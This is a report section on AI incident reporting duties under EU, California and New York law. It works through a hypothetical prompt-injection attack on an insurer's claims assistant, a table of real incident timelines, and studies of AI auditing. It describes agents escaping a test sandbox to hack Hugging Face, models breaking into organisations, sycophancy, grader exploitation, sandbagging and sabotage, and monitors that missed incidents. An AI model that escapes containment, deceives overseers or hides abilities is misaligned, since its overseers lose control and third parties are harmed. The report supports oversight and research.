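Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but a provider that traces the harm to its system on day three can't wait until day 15. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The 15 days can also start when a deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a provider needs contracts that require its customers to tell it about incidents quickly.

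The Act uses "provider" more broadly than the earlier sections of this report do. It includes a company that has an AI system developed for it and puts the system into service under its own name. The insurer may therefore be the provider of its claims assistant, even though another company supplies the model. Lawyers should settle which company is the provider before an incident, or each may assume that the other will report it.

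*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The regulation didn't amend Article 73, which formally applied from August 2026, but Article 73 appears to cover no systems until the classification rules apply. This is an inference from the two texts, and no court has confirmed it.

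Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rules probably wouldn't cover the claims assistant anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not refunds of inspection fees.

The European Commission was due to publish guidance on the reporting duty by August 2025. It released a draft that September, which also addresses overlaps with other EU reporting laws (Latham & Watkins, 2025). The final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

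Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. The AI engineer's replays in a copy of the system would comply, but rewriting the live prompt to see whether the fault disappeared might not.

Providers of **the most capable general-purpose models** must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. The deadline, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific limits: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The insurer has no duty to report under these rules, but its provider might, and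 the provider may learn of an incident only if the insurer reports it to them.

**California and New York.** SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list. They are:

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
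- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Oddly, SB 53's list means that a developer needn't report the theft of its weights if nobody is hurt, but must report the deception even then. The reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents and uses "large frontier developer" for a separate duty to summarise risk assessments. That is broader than the account in CalMatters (2025), which describes the law as targeting only companies with $500 million in annual revenue.

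New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The 72-hour deadline comes from the governor's announcement when she signed the original Act in December 2025, so developers should check it against the amended text. Illinois's Act adds its own reporting deadlines from 1 January 2027.

**Data protection and cybersecurity** laws are older but also changing. The Commission has proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and requiring them to report only breaches that pose a high risk. Freshfields (2026) reported in July 2026 that the data and cybersecurity package was still being negotiated, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. Companies should keep working to the 72-hour deadline until then.

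### The dates for the refund incident

Suppose the attack happened on Saturday 14 November 2026 and the 40 customers live in New York, California and Ireland, where the insurer operates through a regulated subsidiary. At 11:00 on Sunday the head of legal concludes that the incident is reportable in New York and major under DORA.

| Whom the insurer tells | Clock starts | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
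| Irish financial regulator | Classification, Sunday 11:00 | Sunday 15:00 |
| Irish data-protection regulator | Awareness of the leak, Sunday 10:30 | Wednesday 18 November, 10:30 |
| New York financial regulator | Determination, Sunday 11:00 | Wednesday 18 November, 11:00 |
| Customers in Ireland, if the risk to them is high | Awareness of the leak, Sunday 10:30 | Without undue delay |
| Customers in California | Discovery, Sunday 10:30 | 15 December |
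| Model provider and payment company | As the contracts specify | Both already contacted on Saturday night |

EU rules give some financial firms extra time when a deadline falls on a weekend, but the insurer shouldn't plan on it. A company that tracked only AI laws would miss every deadline in the table. None of them comes from an AI law, because the assistant is probably not high-risk, the insurer doesn't develop frontier models, and nobody was hurt.

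The starting times are open to dispute. If one of the conversations the SOC analyst opened at 21:44 on Saturday contained a stranger's medical letter, a regulator could argue that the insurer became aware of the leak then. The 72 hours would end at 21:44 on Tuesday, nearly 13 hours sooner. Sending a first notice by Tuesday evening and correcting it later is safer than arguing about when the analyst should have seen the letter.

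The lawyers write the notices, but most of the facts have to come from the people who investigate.

| Question | AI team supplies | Security team supplies |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | How the hidden text led the assistant to other customers' documents | The accounts and networks the attacker used |
| When? | Which model and prompt versions had the fault, and since when | The first and last malicious conversations, and when containment worked |
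| Whose data leaked? | The documents retrieved and the text that reached each reply | The customers those documents belong to, and any other account that received them |
| Has it stopped? | Replay results before and after the repair | Results of the search for other accounts, sessions and copied keys |
| What has the insurer done? | The change to document search and its test results | Accounts locked, tokens cancelled and evidence preserved |

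The security and AI teams have to work together to count the victims. The search software may have retrieved documents about 60 customers, while the replies quoted documents about only 40. The attacker saw the replies, so 40 is the better estimate, but the first notice could give a range of 40 to 60 if nobody has yet read every conversation. The AI team also has to compare the quoted text with the real documents, which an analyst used to ordinary data theft might not think to do. A model can invent a convincing medical letter, and an invented letter about a real customer isn't a leak from that customer's file, though it may cause other problems.

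### Voluntary channels

The insurer can also share information that no law requires it to report. CISA's playbook for AI security incidents includes a checklist for this, with items such as how a company detected an attack and which systems the attack affected. The insurer could send the hidden text with customers' details removed. The checklist is less suitable for the eight mistaken refunds, which involved no attacker. Legal protection for companies that share such information depends partly on a 2015 US statute. Congress let it lapse in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily, so counsel should check that it is in force before the insurer shares anything.

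Frontier developers can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says members exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum plays no part in mandatory reporting. An insurer isn't a frontier developer, so the forum would hear about a new attack on the insurer's assistant only if the model provider passed the information on.

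Anyone can submit a report to a public database such as the AI Incident Database, so outsiders can record an incident that the company responsible does not want to publicise. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), by the database's founder, describes 6,173 reports collected over eight years. People review each submission, and people and software classify it.

Incident databases differ in what they count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD's definition, which its own monitor uses, requires harm that has occurred. An upload containing a hidden instruction that failed could therefore count in the first but not the second. The totals also don't measure how safe AI is. If reports double while use triples, reports per use fall by a third. McGregor makes the same point about self-driving cars, where researchers have to compare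 harm with miles driven. For a claims assistant, the equivalent would be the number of conversations, which companies rarely publish.

California's official reports are harder for outsiders to use. Developers and the public can file them confidentially through a portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters notes that even the copies sent to legislators may be redacted. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so a deployer may learn that an incident happened without learning whether its own provider was involved.

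### Disclosing early or waiting

The main argument for early disclosure is that other people can act on it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. If another insurer runs the same model with a similar refund tool, each day without a warning could cost it about $19,000 at the attacker's pace of 16 refunds an hour. The 40 customers can't protect themselves until they know, and the payment company can't cancel a stolen token it hasn't heard about. The Commission's second reason is accountability, because a company that alone decides what outsiders learn can leave out its own mistakes.

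Firms have several reasons to wait before reporting an incident. Early facts are often wrong, and a firm that reports 40 affected customers on Monday and 400 on Thursday alarms people a second time. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them, but short deadlines are a real problem when investigators need hundreds of replays to establish a cause. The Forum also cautions against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, which could make companies reluctant to share at all.

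Liability is another reason. McGregor observes that companies need to catalogue accidents to improve their products, but product liability makes this politically difficult. He thinks cooperation on security is commercially simpler. If so, a company would more readily share the attacker's hidden text than the eight mistaken refunds, although both harm customers. Lawyers may also want to review a document before it leaves the company, since disclosing it can waive legal privilege. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A customer could still sue over the facts, however.

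Security teams worry that disclosing an incident too early can help attackers. If the insurer publishes the hidden text before it repairs document search, others can copy it. An announcement on Saturday night would have warned the attacker to switch accounts.

These are good reasons to withhold technical details from the public for a time, but much weaker reasons to keep the news from regulators, the payment company or the 40 customers, who can act without seeing the hidden text. Reporting in stages also removes much of the worry about wrong facts, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and SB 53 allows an amended one. The insurer could tell the people affected as soon as it has confirmed the leak, share the attack privately with its provider, and publish an account after the repair passes its retest. It should set the publication date when it decides to wait, because nobody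 inside the company will feel pressed to publish once the repair is finished.

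## How recent incidents were found and how long it took

Most reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit the weeks or months that may pass before anyone notices. The table below covers nine incidents. The first three involved products that customers were using. The other six occurred when AI agents reached outside systems or websites while companies were training or testing them. A blank cell means the date or route is unconfirmed.

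| Incident | Start | First signal, and who noticed | Containment | Outsiders told | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 24 April 2025 | Usage data and complaints, by 27 April; OpenAI and users | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Public statement, 29 April | Live monitoring and outsiders |
| Faults that degraded Claude (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025, two more in late August | Complaints from early August; users | Fixes and rollbacks, 2 to 18 September | Full public account, 17 September | Outsiders |
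| Espionage using Claude Code (Anthropic) | | Suspicious activity, mid-September 2025; Anthropic | Accounts banned | Public report, 13 November | Anthropic's own misuse detection |
| Test of an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Transcripts gathered for outside reviewers, August; Anthropic | | Affected parties, date unconfirmed | Later log review |
| Tests of three other Claude models | From April 2026 | Transcript review, 23 and 24 July; Anthropic | Cyber evaluations stopped, 23 July | Affected organisations from 27 July, public 30 July | Later log review |
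| Gemini breach of three companies (Google) | May 2026 | | | Google confirmed it about four months later | |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | | | Australian government, 10 September | |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11 July 2026 | Security alerts by 13 July, Hugging Face; alert on 19 July, OpenAI | Access cut on 13 July, tests stopped from 19 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public 21 July | Live monitoring, first by the victim |
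| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September; Anthropic | Test ended | Police, 7 October | |

### Products in public use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had done well in prepared tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users in the A/B test liked the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

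The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it also counts in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people would score well in both training and testing. An auditor who finds the same measure used for both should ask for a second test that doesn't depend on it.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that complaints were widespread by then. OpenAI recognized the problem three days after release, which is fast compared with the other incidents in this table, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500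 million users a week. OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes said too little about what had changed. Businesses that noticed odd answers that weekend therefore had little information to explain them.

The faults in Claude lasted longer, partly because each affected only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first to 5 August, when software began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could discard the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the first fault much worse. It peaked two days later, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

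Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all failed to identify the problem. The evaluations missed the damage because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

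A larger benchmark might not have helped. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 375 test requests sent through the live servers would have had a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request. But one slightly worse answer in 375 would be indistinguishable from the normal variation between runs. Comparing the length of each request with the type of server that handled it would probably have exposed the first fault much sooner, because that check doesn't require judging the quality of answers. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

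Anthropic's own detection worked better against deliberate misuse. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity, and its Threat Intelligence team attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had used the coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and some of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic detected them. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and added defences to flag similar attacks.

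The provider was well placed to notice this campaign because it could see how the same accounts behaved towards many targets, while each target could see only its own intrusion. Providers are much less able to notice a fault like the insurer's mistaken refunds, where every request looks ordinary and the error appears only in the deployer's payment ledger.

### Alerts before the Hugging Face attack

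In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, its monitoring had raised two alerts about the agents' activity before the break-in.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the store offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it down, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cyber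 evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

An even earlier sign came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. But in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

So the main failure was in how people responded to the alerts. An analyst who sees a port scan inside a hacking test can reasonably conclude that the test is working, and an engineer who sees agents swapping notes may consider it a curiosity. Someone with the authority to stop the run had to connect the two observations. OpenAI now plans written severity levels for such behaviour and clearer rules about who may pause a test. The plan resembles the responsibility and alert tables for the claims assistant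 and has the same weakness, since OpenAI hasn't yet shown that staff will use it under pressure.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an alert system in which a language model separates suspicious security signals from the daily noise. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut their access on 13 July.

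Accounts of the detection date conflict. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", in a notice reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Either way, about two days passed between the agents' entry and their removal.

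Hugging Face didn't know who the attacker was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI's technical report adds that Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The companies could match their records only because both had kept such identifiers.

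### The outside investigations

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. It also asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

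The investigation was independent but narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also attributes those dates to OpenAI, but Redwood's web version gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods begin after the observation in late May and end before the alert of 19 July. The investigators also studied the agents, not the people responding to them. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff didn't escalate the early signs, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing that process.

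After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and letting independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's later agreement with METR has broader terms. Anthropic's alignment assessment of the incidents in its own tests describes an initial period of eight weeks that the two can extend, access to transcripts from outside the incident dates, and permission for employees to share confidential information. METR hadn't reported its findings when Anthropic published the assessment, so it is too early to say how much the extra access revealed.

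### What the log reviews uncovered

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic within three days to incidents that its own routines had missed for up to about three months, which is a good argument for disclosing early.

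In one incident, a model published a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 machines had already run it, and the removal didn't lead anyone to discover Anthropic's part in the incident.

In its July review, Anthropic used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Assembling transcripts for METR's outside investigation in August led staff to these runs and to a fourth incident, from January, before METR had examined anything.

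Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is some evidence that the search works, but four successes can't rule out a search that misses about half of such incidents. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test also favored the search, because Anthropic knew about these four incidents when it designed the search. Anthropic could learn more by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

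Retrospective reviews uncovered cases that nobody had caught as they happened. But they provide little evidence of how well live monitoring works, because the models in these tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The company later checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July review. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught them. The classifiers that protect one of its released models would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that examines models' reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. That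 miss supports the earlier advice to check a model's explanations against a record from the system it acted on. However, the company was testing its own monitors on known cases, and new incidents may be harder to catch.

Sometimes a log review is the only option. Anthropic let about 50,000 contractors use its models with certain safety filters turned off, and they generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Turning off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so none of them reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model go through the raw transcripts. An auditor can test for this kind of fault by switching off a filter in a safe copy of the system and checking that its alerts still arrive.

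### Time to detect and time to notify

The TechRadar columnist cites three delays to show how long outsiders wait, though these figures don't all measure the same thing: 72 days for the false police tip, 84 days for the Medicare portal and roughly four months for the Gemini breach.

The columnist's figure of 72 days is how long Anthropic took to detect the incident, and the Philadelphia police department's statement supports it. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police that it had discovered this on 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery and 81 days after the tip.

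The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* that their website had marked it as spam, and that they found it in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. The test's instructions may help explain why Anthropic took so long. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they prohibited the model from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions might have found nothing wrong.

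The 84 days run from the Medicare breach, reported as 18 June, to OpenAI's notice to Australia, reported as 10 September. The columnist doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the delay could have been in detecting it, in notifying Australia, or both. The four months end when Google confirmed the Gemini breach, but Google may have found it earlier, and the three companies may have heard about it at another time. Both figures come from the columnist, who sells security services, so they are less certain than the 72 days.

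| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 test | 6 to 8 months | | |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 88 to 117 days |
| Gemini breach | | | About 4 months, to confirmation |
| Medicare portal | | | 84 days |
| Hugging Face attack, from OpenAI's side | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

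The ranges allow for any day in the months Anthropic names. The three days apply only to the organisations it reached. It was still trying to contact the third when it announced the incidents.

In every incident where both times are known, detection took much longer than notification. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the police department would have waited 75 days instead of 81. Finding the tip in a weekly check of submitted forms would have shortened the wait by about two months. The police's complaint about the nine days between discovery and notice was still fair, because Anthropic already knew whom to call.

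Slow detection also gives victims less time to save evidence before their logs are deleted. The columnist points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. With that limit, the Australian agency would have had six days to save its records after OpenAI's notice, and the Philadelphia police would have had nine. The companies in the Gemini case would have lost theirs if they first heard about the breach when Google confirmed it. An insurer that keeps its portal logs for a year could still investigate in all three situations.

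### What the table leaves out

The table includes only incidents that have been found, so it is biased towards quick discoveries, especially among recent incidents. Suppose a company has one incident a month and takes seven months to find each. A table compiled in October would include none that began after March, so the company would appear to have had no incidents that summer. The short delays for July's incidents may partly reflect this bias.

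Companies also choose much of what they disclose. The columnist counted roughly 30 disclosed cases and puts the likely total above 80 by his own tally, but he hasn't published the list. According to Anderson, Anthropic has acknowledged that a model submitted forms to a government website, but the company hasn't named the site. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic declined to give them information they requested about its July incidents.

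Early accounts of incidents can also change. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed and found that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real.

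Every company in the table whose AI caused an incident is a large developer, not an insurer, bank or hospital using another company's model. Deployers like these may have fewer incidents, or they may keep fewer transcripts and publish less. The table doesn't show which, so its delays are a poor estimate of how long a fault in an insurer's claims assistant would go unnoticed.

None of these incidents is confirmed to have been found by a scheduled audit, but this isn't evidence that audits fail. When an auditor finds an excessive permission and the owner removes it, no incident follows and the company has little reason to publish anything. A fair comparison of detection methods would need to count the faults each one found, including those that never caused harm, and the faults they all missed.

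Start dates are uncertain because investigators usually work them out afterwards. Anthropic's postmortem of the Claude faults dates the third one to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another, a difference that hardly matters. The time to detect the Hugging Face attack varies much more, depending on which event counts as the start. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came 8 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, 11 days after they regained internet access, and 54 days after they first reached the internet through the software store in May. All three figures are correct, so anyone who quotes a time to detect should name the event it starts from.

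## What studies show about audits and joint response

Faults that auditors catch in time never appear among public incidents, so judging audits takes experiments. These have to test separately whether auditors can find a fault, whether the organisation then changes anything, and whether its incidents become shorter. An auditor could find the claims assistant's refund fault in a day, and the insurer could ignore it. The insurer could also fix that fault and still need all night to contain the next attack. The evidence is strongest on finding faults and weakest on shortening incidents.

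### Finding planted faults

Researchers can tell what an audit missed only if they know what was wrong with the model. They therefore train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask auditors who don't know what the misbehavior is to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic test of whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. Researchers trained the model to do whatever it believed would score highly with the automated grader used in its training, including exploiting the grader's known errors. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

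The fourth team lacked two kinds of access, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic later gave AI auditors the same puzzle, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that both kinds were key to solving it. The provider keeps the model's weights and training data, so when a deployer such as an insurer investigates the model itself, its auditors lack the same access as the fourth team. They do have the prompts, permissions, logs and payment ledger, which the teams in the experiment didn't need.

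A single AI auditor solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would have a 43% chance of including at least one correct answer (1 − 0.87⁴), but someone would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. Anthropic also developed its auditors on the same puzzle it used to test them, so they may do worse on a new one.

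A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what the behaviour was. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor tried each model 16 times with each set of tools.

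With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, had the model under test continue each one as plain text, and gave the auditor all the results. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, the technique did not improve the success rate, and in two-thirds of those attempts the auditor never used it.

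More evidence sometimes made the auditor less successful. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of conversations that Petri, the probing tool described earlier, had produced with its standard seeds. It became better at noticing that a model agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but worse at noticing that a model withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Auditors given the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue theories taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. An insurer that gives its auditors a vendor's scan on the first morning could have the same problem, so it would be safer to let them investigate on their own first.

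How the models were trained mattered as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a real model with a real fault. A claims assistant with an accidental fault hasn't been trained to conceal it, which should make the fault easier to find. But the auditor in the experiment knew that each model had exactly one planted behaviour, while real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find.

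### Auditors also have to clear healthy systems

All 56 models in AuditBench had a flaw, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. An auditor who made ten guesses and got one right counted as successful, but at an insurer someone would have to investigate the nine wrong guesses too.

Two other experiments included harmless models, with very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two concealed their abilities in tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that made them look suspicious. A second team spent 160 person-hours and classified only one model correctly. It missed one that was concealing its abilities and wrongly classified all three harmless ones as concealing theirs. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right,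 fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two that had no such training. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

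Concealment probably explains much of the difference. Taylor and colleagues let the first team design its models to defeat the second, but the saboteur models in the other experiment were not trained to hide what they did. One wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Each experiment used only five models and one team or person, so neither gives a reliable success rate.

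The saboteur test is more informative about how to read results. The AI auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two and almost always scored those conversations correctly. But its averages and summary obscured that evidence, because even the healthy models behaved erratically at times. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

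The same would happen at the insurer. If 20 of 200,000 conversations exposed a stranger's file, the average safety score would barely move, and a monthly chart would look flat. Reading the 100 worst-scoring conversations would take about three hours at two minutes each and could reveal the fault, provided the grading model gave low scores to the ones that exposed files.

These experiments all planted behaviour in a model. They didn't test whether auditors notice an account with too many permissions, a filter that was switched off or a log feed that stopped. Such faults are probably easier to find, since an auditor can compare a setting with the approved one. But an organisation that wants to know how often its auditors find them will have to plant some itself.

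### What organisations do with the results

In 2018, the Gender Shades study reported that face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested these companies' products after the results became public, to see whether the companies had acted on the findings. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't named.

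| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in the second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not audited | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not audited | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, and both unnamed ones did worse than any of them. This suggests that being named in a public audit made a difference, but doesn't prove it, because the companies were not chosen at random and those in the first audit may have been improving already. The companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so some of the gain could be specific to that test. The audit was unusually hard to ignore because it gave a simple number for each company and received wide press coverage, unlike an internal report on a claims assistant.

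New York City tried to create public pressure through Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants.

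The 373 employers with no audit to be found did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing audit result also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

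The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department also relied mainly on complaints, and job applicants are unlikely to complain about software that they don't know rejected them.

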